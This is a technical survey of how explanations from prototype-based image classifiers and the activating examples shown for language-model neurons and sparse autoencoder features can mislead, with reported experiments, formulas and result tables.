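For ProtoTree, upsampling was barely better than choosing pixels at random. It did much better for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs to the bird, which made upsampling more likely to select important pixels.

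The random column also shows a weakness of the test. Blacking out random pixels lowered ProtoPNet's scores by 23% to 40%, so part of every drop comes from the unnatural black specks. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2% to limit this effect.

In a second test, they counted a displayed patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird's outline. With upsampling, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in new photographs were irrelevant. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. The original display would have led users to conclude that ProtoTree often compares branches and leaves, mostly because of how the patches were cropped. But the 5% threshold is lenient, since a patch that is nine-tenths foliage would pass. A method that always highlighted the bird would also pass, whatever the network used, so the deletion test is needed as well.

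A longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme et al., 2023), cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display made the opposite error by hiding a real dependence on an irrelevant artefact, such as a watermark.

PRP can also be used to estimate how large an area matters in practice. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, deleting less than 2% of the photograph reduced the average score to below a fifth of its original value. With VGG19, this took around 7%, even though VGG19 has the smaller theoretical receptive field. This partly answers the objection from receptive fields, because most of a score can depend on a few pixels even when every pixel can affect it, although those few pixels may lie outside the crop.

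PRP is not reliably better than upsampling either. In Carmichael and colleagues' restoration test, it clearly beat upsampling on a shortened ResNet18, where the score returned after 25% of the pixels were restored with PRP and 97% with upsampling. On a shortened ResNet50, PRP did slightly worse, with 100% of the pixels required against 98% for upsampling. The ranking of the methods depends on the network and on whether the test removes or restores pixels.

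### Changing the photograph outside the box

One can also change everything except the highlighted region. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, did this for every test photograph in CUB. They found the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of pixels in its upsampled map, twice the share that ProtoPNet's original rule keeps. Then they altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. If the box contained everything that affected the score, the score would not change.

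For ProtoPNet with a ResNet34 base, the score fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The highlighted box often moved, and an average of 13.5 more prototypes from other species outranked the original one. With VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, the score fell by only 7.0%.

Sacha and colleagues then tried two changes to training. The first, an alignment loss, runs each photograph through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. The second, random masking, covers one to six rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs. The results for ProtoPNet with ResNet34 were:

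| Training | Fall in score | Accuracy before alteration | Accuracy after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random masking | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Random masking and alignment loss | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Random masking achieved most of the improvement on its own and also raised ordinary accuracy. It added almost nothing to training time, whereas the alignment loss made training about 40% longer. The correction helped less with ProtoPool, a network that shares prototypes between species, where it reduced the fall in score only from 11.2% to 8.4%. TesNet, which compares vectors by projection instead of distance, lost only 3.4% without any correction. Comparisons between networks are rough, though, because the same change in a latent patch can produce a different percentage fall under each similarity formula.

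The alterations in this benchmark are a worst case. They show that pixels outside the box can change the score, but ordinary backgrounds might rarely do so. The corrected networks may also have improved partly because they became more resistant to altered pixels in general, since half of their training photographs contained noise or grey rectangles.

### Vision transformers

The problem is more severe in vision transformers, which divide a photograph into small squares and give each square a vector. Self-attention layers then update every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, so each vector's receptive field is the whole photograph from the first such layer onwards. Methods for displaying matches have changed less than the networks. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) forms prototypes by averaging clusters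 of these vectors. To measure how much a class's prototypes overlap, it still resizes each similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a box of fixed size around the peak.

Some vectors contain little information about their own square. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) describes an earlier finding that very large transformers store information about the whole image in the vectors of squares whose own content is redundant. If a prototype matched such a vector, the crop might show plain sky while the score depended on the bird elsewhere in the image.

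In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vectors of one body part reveal about the others. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes such as wing colour from the vectors of each part, and compared the precision from the part the attribute describes with that from the other parts. For the transformer DINOv3 on images of birds, precision was only 0.019 higher from the part described, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they blocked all attention between parts, the difference grew to 0.070. On photographs of faces, it grew from 0.036 to 0.266. The difference for birds stayed small even without attention between parts, probably because the colours of a bird's head and wings tend to be correlated.

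A classifier need not use all the information in a vector, so Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested the classifiers themselves. They ran each region that a network cites in its explanation through the transformer alone, without the rest of the photograph, and measured accuracy on CUB. Then they retrained the last layers under the same restriction:

| Network | Usual accuracy | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained |
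|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

The middle column exaggerates the problem because these networks had never seen isolated fragments in training, so the last column is a fairer measure. There, PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy, which shows that its regions contain enough information to identify most birds, even if the original network also used the surroundings. ProtoViT, the network that could classify birds with car prototypes, recovered very little. This is partly because its regions are small, but with larger ones it still reached only 44.8%.

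Tomczyk and colleagues also painted over each part with the photograph's average colour. The five networks still assigned the painted part 66% to 86% of its original evidence, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

Their own network, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately and lets parts interact only in pairs, which it lists as separate terms in the explanation. It retained 5.9% of a part's evidence after the same painting. Its accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for a version with full attention, so the restriction lowers accuracy only slightly, at least on birds. The whole photograph still has some influence, because IsoPartFormer uses features of the whole object to decide where one part ends and the next begins.

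### Location and property

A crop can pass all of these tests and still mislead, as in the earlier example of a red head displayed for a prototype that responds only to shape. The tests remove, restore or alter pixels without separating colour from outline or texture, so they don't show which of these properties the prototype responds to. Xu-Darme and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a network can rely on the right object and still use information a person would not understand.

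## Testing whether visual similarity matches the model's similarity

A viewer compares two image patches by eye, whereas the network compares their vectors. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a display of prototypes makes sense only if a ProtoPNet and a person judge the same pairs of patches to be similar. They reason that when one person explains an identification to another by pointing at two beaks, the explanation works only if the listener finds the beaks similar for the same reasons.

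Two patches may have close vectors but look nothing alike, or look the same but have distant vectors. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both possibilities on ProtoPNets they had trained on the CUB bird photographs.

### Moving a match with faint noise

To get a high score for patches that look nothing alike, the researchers started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched a sensible place in it, such as the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would raise the prototype's score somewhere else, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. The search took 40 small steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see. In the published example, the head prototype matched the stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still named the right species.

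Tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a score depends on 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit of 8/255 is about 0.03. Raising every value with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowering the rest by 0.03 increases the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. Over small changes, real networks are often close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

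The paper mainly shows selected examples, but an appendix reports results for 200 correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the five highest-scoring prototypes and counted a success if at least one scored higher at a new position than at its old one. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 base and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds this kind of noise to the training photographs, cut these rates to 34% and 27%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

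Someone has to compute the noise separately for each photograph, so the success rates don't measure how often a ProtoPNet makes absurd matches in normal use. They still show that a high score doesn't prove two patches look alike.

### Compressing half the species

The opposite failure can occur without an attacker. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all the photographs of those species to 20% quality before training. Something similar could happen by accident if the pictures of some classes came from a different source.

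They then gave the network compressed test photographs of these species, noted the score of the best-matching prototype, and repeated the test with the same photographs uncompressed. The two versions look nearly identical, but in the examples shown the score dropped sharply without compression. The prototypes that scored highest on one version often did not score highest on the other.

Accuracy also fell. With ResNet-18, it was 80.2% when the test photographs were compressed as in training and 44.8% when none were compressed. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose photographs had been compressed in training, and accuracy on those must have fallen by about 70 points. The network had evidently learned to use the compression artefacts, but a viewer who saw a matching pair of heads would have no reason to suspect this.

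As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. The scores then varied much less between the two versions, but the problem did not disappear. They say both remedies reduce accuracy, but any loss here was small. On uncompressed photographs, the three base networks reached accuracies of 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3%, compared with 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% for ordinary ProtoPNets.

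Apart from these accuracies, the evidence on compression consists of individual examples. The appendix shows more cases where the experiment succeeded but doesn't report the average change in score over the test set. Hoffmann and colleagues present the work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They are more concerned about medical imaging than about birds. A viewer will immediately spot an absurd match between birds, but people may hope to learn from the network which patterns matter in medical images, and would not notice a wrong one.

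### Changing one property at a time

A person and a network can also judge the same two patches to be similar for different reasons. For example, a person may match the red head by its colour when the prototype responds only to shape. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes a way to find which visual features the network relies on. The researchers make five altered copies of each photograph. One has its hue shifted by up to a tenth of the colour circle, and the other four have lower contrast, lower saturation, shapes warped along a wave, and smoothed texture, respectively. They set the strength of each change so that all five move the latent vectors by the same distance on average.

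The importance of a property in one photograph is the drop in the prototype's score, *g* − *ĝ*, where *g* is the score before the change and *ĝ* the score at the same position afterwards. To describe the prototype in general, the researchers average these drops over all training photographs *k*, giving more weight to those that matched well to begin with:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k - \hat{g}_k)}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

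The weights matter because most photographs don't contain the part in question. Suppose a hue shift lowers a prototype's score from 6 to 2 in one photograph and leaves it at 0.5 in two others, where the part is absent. The plain average drop is 1.3, which understates the effect of hue. Weighting each drop by the original score gives 6 × 4 / 7, or about 3.4.

For one prototype in the paper, whose patch shows red webbed feet, hue was by far the most important property and shape counted for little. The researchers checked this by finding the photographs of other species that scored highest against the prototype, and these showed birds with red feet that were not webbed. A viewer who saw only the patch would probably guess that the prototype responds to webbed feet, and would expect a high score for any bird that has them. A better prediction is that a land bird with red feet will score well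 and a bird with black webbed feet will not. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but the photographs that matched it best had light and dark stripes around the eye.

Averages can hide differences between photographs. For one prototype, shape was the most important property overall, but some photographs matched it because of their hue, texture or contrast. Printing "shape" beside the patch would mislead viewers about those photographs, so each property's importance for the individual photograph is worth showing too.

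The results also depend on which changes the researchers chose. Shifting the hue by a tenth of the colour circle turns red into orange, so a prototype that responds to any warm colour might appear not to depend on hue. Smoothing the texture can blur outlines, which mixes texture with shape. The changes apply to the whole photograph, so part of a drop in similarity may come from pixels outside the displayed patch. The researchers compared importance scores from training and test photographs, concluded that they agree, and took this as evidence that the scores are reliable. They cite extremely small p-values in support, but a small p-value would normally mean that two averages differ.

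### Checking matches against annotated body parts

If a prototype stands for a beak, its best match should fall on the beak in every photograph of the species. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) based two scores on this idea in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They used CUB because it marks the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph.

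For prototype *j* and photograph *x*, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak of the upsampled similarity map. They record the body parts inside the box as a list *o*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) of 15 entries, with a 1 for each part inside and a 0 for each part outside. The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species:

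$$a_j = \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j} o_j(x), \qquad S_{\mathrm{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\max(a_j) \ge 0.8\}.$$

*I*<sub>j</sub> is the set of those test photographs, *M* is the number of prototypes, and **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a species has 30 test photographs. If the box contains the beak in 27 of them, the prototype scores 0.9 and counts as consistent. If the box contains only a wing in 20 and only the belly in the other 10, the prototype scores 0.67, which is too low to count as consistent.

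The stability score measures how often the box contains exactly the same parts after random noise ξ, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has been added to the photograph:

$$S_{\mathrm{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j}\mathbf{1}\{o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\}.$$

On five base networks, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%, so most of its prototypes had no fixed body part. Huang and colleagues then built a network of their own. It encourages the later layers to keep the spatial structure of the earlier ones, and it lets each prototype count only towards its own species. Zhu and colleagues later retrained both networks on DINOv2, a vision transformer that had learned from images without labels, and compared them with their own:

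| Network | Base network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet34 | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet34 | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |
| ProtoPNet | DINOv2 | 1.3% | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | DINOv2 | 67.8% | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | DINOv2 | 66.4% | 83.0% | 90.8% |

*OPAL* (2026) introduces a more recent prototype network and reports that it scores 50.5% on consistency and 75.9% on stability, ranking second on both measures among the networks compared.

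Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally had higher consistency, and took this as a sign that interpretability and accuracy go together. ProtoPNet on DINOv2 is a clear exception, since it classified 88.2% of the birds correctly although hardly any of its prototypes matched the same body part across images.

The same row also shows a weakness in the stability score. If a box lies on the sky both before and after the noise is added, both lists of body parts are empty, so the match counts as stable. Zhu and colleagues observed that ProtoPNet's strongest matches with transformers fell mostly on the background, which may be why its stability was 63.8% while its consistency was almost zero.

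High consistency also does not establish what a prototype responds to. The box covers about a tenth of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so it can hold the beak, an eye and the throat together. Its position comes from upsampling, which can put it in the wrong place. A prototype for red heads and a prototype for round heads could both reach 100%. The threshold can also reject a good prototype. If branches hide the tail in a quarter of the photographs, a perfect tail detector may reach only 0.75.

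### Datasets without part annotations

Consistency and stability scores require labels for the parts of each object, which few datasets have. *OPAL* uses five benchmarks but could compute these scores only on CUB, a dataset of bird images. Schlinge and colleagues faced the same limit when they compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets. A designer who applies prototypes to chest X-rays therefore has no such scores, and good results on bird images are weak evidence of how the prototypes will behave on X-rays.

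Some checks need no annotations. Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of images, added noise, compression and blur, and measured how far each prototype's score and best-matching position moved. PIP-Net was the most robust, as expected, since it is trained to match altered versions of the same image. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on NICO, a dataset with ten kinds of animal, than on birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that ProtoPNet relies on simpler features when the classes are easy to tell apart. If so, stability on a hard dataset does not predict stability on an easy one.

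Zhu and colleagues measured whether the prototypes of one class match different places. Their distinctiveness score is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of each pair of prototypes. With five prototypes per species on DINOv2, ProtoPNet scored 12% and their own network scored 94%. A viewer shown five ProtoPNet matches for one bird would therefore usually see nearly the same region five times.

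Neither check can replace the annotations. A prototype that always matched a hospital's watermark would keep its position under mild changes, and its box would not overlap with those of prototypes that matched the lungs, so someone would still have to look at the matches and recognise the watermark.

### Prototypes that mix several concepts

A prototype can have low consistency because it responds to two or more things that a person would keep apart. *Personalized Interpretability* gives a working definition of inconsistency for PIP-Net, where each prototype is one output channel. A prototype is inconsistent if its highest-scoring patches include at least two separate groups that show different visual features, with at least two patches in each group.

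Since a network may have hundreds of prototypes, the researchers search for mixed ones automatically. For each prototype, they link any two patches whose vectors are similar enough, then look for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. They rank prototypes highest when their groups differ most from each other.

Their method, called YoursProtoP, splits such a prototype in three steps:

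1. It copies the prototype's channel, along with the weights that connect it to the classes.
2. A user, or the automatic search, sorts the patches into concept A and concept B.
3. Training adjusts only the two copies, so that one responds to A and the other to B, while patches that belong to other prototypes score low on both.

The softmax helps separate the copies because the channel values at each position must add up to 1. If a patch scored 0.90 on the original channel, it scores about 0.47 on each copy at first, and any increase in one copy's score then comes mostly from a decrease in the other's.

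Nauta and colleagues' purity measures how often a prototype's top patches show the same body part. On CUB, splitting the ten most inconsistent prototypes raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. One prototype that had mixed heads and wings was split into one for heads and one for wings. Most participants in a small study judged the split prototypes more consistent.

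Each split separates only two concepts, so a prototype that mixes three must be split again. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with exactly known parts, accuracy fell as the researchers split more prototypes. One split produced a prototype for legs and another for a red wing together with a leg, and many people would still call the second one mixed. The method also changes the network, so the new patches explain the altered network, not the one that made the earlier predictions.

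### How many similarities guarantee a prediction

The displayed matches together may not account for the prediction, even if a viewer understands each one correctly. ProtoPNet's explanations list only the highest-scoring prototypes, and another photograph could fit the same list but receive a different label. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) look for lists that rule this out. An abductive latent explanation is a set of statements about a photograph's latent vectors, such as "this patch has a similarity of 8 to that prototype". By definition, every image that satisfies the statements gets the same prediction.

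Their example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The weighted sums are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would be "it has a royal beak, with a score of 8, and nothing else scored higher". A second photograph has scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The same explanation fits it, but its sums are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

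If the explanation also includes the neck patch's score of 3, the three prototypes left out can score at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. The sums are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so two similarities are enough to guarantee the prediction.

Real networks need far more. Soria and colleagues added prototypes in order of score until the prediction was certain. On every dataset except handwritten digits, this took more than ten on average, so they conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading in this sense. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other ways of measuring similarity. On CUB, they found:

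| Network | Average number of similarities needed | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 218 | 83.9% |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 211 | 81.4% |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 44 | 82.5% |
| TesNet | 58 | 156 | 86.8% |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 38 | 82.7% |

PIP-Net needs so few partly because most of its classification weights are zero and none are negative. The standard deviation of the number needed is twice the average, so a minority of photographs need many more than 18.

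Distances between prototypes can narrow the possibilities further. If a latent patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. This method measures the size of an explanation by the number of patch-prototype pairs it uses. A ProtoPNet with 49 positions and 2,000 prototypes has 98,000 such pairs. In the 2025 experiments on CUB, explanations of correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, whereas those of incorrect predictions needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues suggest that a large explanation could serve as a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

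These counts are conservative because the guarantee covers every combination of scores that the bounds allow, including many that no real photograph would produce. Ten prototypes might be enough to determine the prediction for nearly all real birds, even when the proof needs 314. A complete list also doesn't show what a person sees in the patches, since the guarantee would hold even for the bird classifiers with car prototypes.

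## Choosing which activating examples to show

Projection gives each prototype a single patch to display. A neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature has no designated example and may activate on thousands of inputs. Whoever builds the display must choose a dataset, decide how much surrounding text to include, and pick a few examples from the full range of activations. The most common rule is top-*k*, which shows the *k* inputs with the highest activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses ten sentences per feature and calls this the standard number.

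### A feature with two topics

Suppose a feature has 10,000 activations in some dataset, 500 from topic A and 9,500 from topic B. Both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 8 for topic A and 4 for topic B.

The 20 strongest A activations are the top 4% of their group, so they lie above about 8 + 1.75 = 9.75. A topic B activation would have to be 5.75 standard deviations above its mean to reach 9.75. The probability of this is about 4.5 in a billion, so the expected number among the 9,500 B activations is about 0.00004. The top 20 will almost certainly all be about A, although B accounts for 95% of the activations.

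A longer list hardly helps. The strongest B activation is typically about 7.8, and around 290 A activations are higher, so a viewer would have to read about that many examples before reaching the first one about B.

Several other sampling rules are in use. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled from each, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the top examples. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes drawing 16 examples from above the median activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quartile, meaning each quarter of the activations when ranked by strength. One can also make an example's chance of selection proportional to its activation.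 In the two-topic case, these rules give very different displays:

| Rule | Expected share of examples about A |
|---|---|
| Top 20 | 100% |
| Equal numbers from 11 intervals of equal width | 38% |
| Top ten plus five from each quartile | 37% |
| Random, from above the median | 10% |
| Random, weighted by activation | 9.5% |
| Random, or equal numbers from each quartile | 5% |

Plain random sampling gives the right proportions but can miss a rare topic. Twenty random examples miss topic A 36% of the time. Sampling above the median leaves out the weaker half of the activations, so a third topic with a mean activation of 2 would almost never appear.

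Sampling equally from intervals of equal width shows both topics but overrepresents the rare one. The interval from 8 to 9 contains about 170 activations and the one from 4 to 5 about 3,200, yet both supply the same number of examples. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes printing each interval's share of all activations beside its examples.

### The BERT study

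The dataset matters as much as the sampling rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT concerned song meanings in one dataset and dates in another, so they measured how common such changes are. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of the marker that BERT adds at the start of every input.

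Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences. A set contained either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the same space, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not which of the three kinds of set they were seeing. Two people examined each set for a shared property, such as similar length or a phrase like "coat of arms":

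| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. That average may come from only a handful of neurons, since there are 25 neuron results in total, with five to eight per dataset.

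The top sentences for the random directions were as coherent as those for the neurons, even though nobody had trained the random directions to detect anything. Ten coherent top sentences are therefore weak evidence that a vector has a meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. So the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each dataset, and may have nothing in common.

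That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences at the edge of a dataset are often close neighbours on the same subject. To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between the two averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. Both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, but they differ in the predicted direction.

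The third explanation is human error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some patterns probably reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others made up 48% of all top-ten entries, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted after removing the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences, so they were not the main cause.

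Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce almost none. Because these trends span the whole range of activations, a list of the ten top sentences can easily miss them.

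### Datasets since the BERT study

One response is to use a more varied dataset. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons in GPT-2 and similar models that promote one particular next word, such as "go". They took 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a collection that includes books, code and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They report the origins of 50 of these sets. Every set drew on at least two of The Pile's component datasets, and 36 drew on four or more.

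If such different texts share a pattern, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. Neo and colleagues also expected neurons tied to a single word to behave more consistently than most. They acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. By the two-topic calculation, if code gave a neuron activations around 8 and novels around 4, the top 20 examples would all be code, however many novels the collection contained.

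The dataset can even determine whether a feature has any examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens, in passages of 256, through an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% activated fewer than 200 times. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. Such features would appear inactive in a dataset that lacked the kind of text they respond to.

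Rare features create another problem for top-*k*. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares four datasets and accepts any feature with at least one activating example. If a feature activates on only six sentences, its "top ten" contains all six, including the weakest. For a common feature, ten sentences may be the top hundredth of a percent of its activating sentences. A "top ten" list can therefore show a feature's whole range or only its strongest activations, and a viewer can tell which only if the page gives the total number of activations.

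### How much context to show

Researchers choose a context length twice, once when they run the model and once when they cut an excerpt for display. The first choice affects which features activate. Paulo and colleagues found that the share of inactive features fell from 15% to 5% when they lengthened passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used to train the SAEs. Some features apparently need more than 256 tokens of text to activate.

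A short snippet can leave out the text that caused an activation. In a pilot study of a tool for browsing features, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*) showed five PhD students snippets containing the most active token and a few words around it. The students often asked to see the whole article. When a user copies a snippet into the tool's test box, the activations may differ from those in the display.

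A snippet can leave it unclear what the text refers to, as one of the tool's own examples shows. A Space Shuttle feature activated weakly on "like something from the uss enterprise", which Kerrigan and colleagues describe as a reference to the aircraft carrier. But the article was labelled as science and technology, and the next example in the list is about Star Trek fans, so the phrase could well refer to the fictional starship. If it does, the activation looks much less like noise.

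Neo and colleagues shortened their prompts by cutting words from the beginning for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. A full news article about a baseball stadium in Oakland became "while baseball stadiums can come and", which still activates the "go" neuron. The remaining words are therefore nearly sufficient to produce the original activation. However, because the shortened prompts differed in length, GPT-4 sometimes explained a component's activity by the length of the text.

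In models like GPT-2, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot cause an activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore describes examples with the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. But later text can help a reader interpret the feature. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for DNA sequences activated on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the DNA letters began. An excerpt that stopped at the active token would contain no DNA letters, so the activation would look like an error.

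### Inputs that do not activate the unit

Activating examples alone don't show which similar texts fail to activate a vector. Neo and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 both active and inactive examples when they studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. One head was active in "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but inactive in "other kinds of work, such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". From the first pair alone, a reader might conclude that the head responds to any phrase ending in "as". Given the inactive pair as well, GPT-4 described the head as responding to approximate times, ranges and comparisons.

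The choice of inactive examples also matters. If a feature activates on one token in a thousand, most random passages will be about something unrelated. Passages about tax law and football fit the labels "coffee" and "hot drinks" equally badly, so they can't help a reader choose between them. A passage about tea on which the feature stays inactive would favour "coffee". To test labels, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses 50 random inactive examples per feature and up to 50 harder ones, on which a feature with a similar decoder vector is active.

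Some features have almost no inactive examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a family of features that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One of them has a label about climate change and its impacts but is active on over 96% of tokens. Readers could not guess this from a page of strong examples about the climate, but they would notice it if they searched for inactive examples or saw a density figure like Neuronpedia's.

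Filtering can hide strong activations too. The coffee feature named in that paper's title activates about as strongly on the marker that opens every text as on text about coffee. The marker can displace real text from the top examples if it counts as an input. Excluding it makes the examples easier to read, but viewers then don't learn that the feature responds to anything other than coffee.

### From strong to weak activations

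Bricken and colleagues tested whether a feature keeps the same meaning across its activation range. An annotator rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Explanations scored higher if they were confident, specific and consistent, and the researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the annotator could not form a hypothesis for the typical neuron. For features, the explanations fitted the stronger activation intervals better than the weaker ones.

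The same pattern appeared in a much larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and chose four features with straightforward interpretations. Claude 3 Opus then rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (text irrelevant to the feature's description) to 3 (text that matched it cleanly). The strongest activations all matched well. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly all of them were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

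*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that many activations are weak. By the researchers' own ratings, the median text that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares naming a feature after its top examples to naming water "the drowning liquid". A stranger would learn little from that name about what water usually does.

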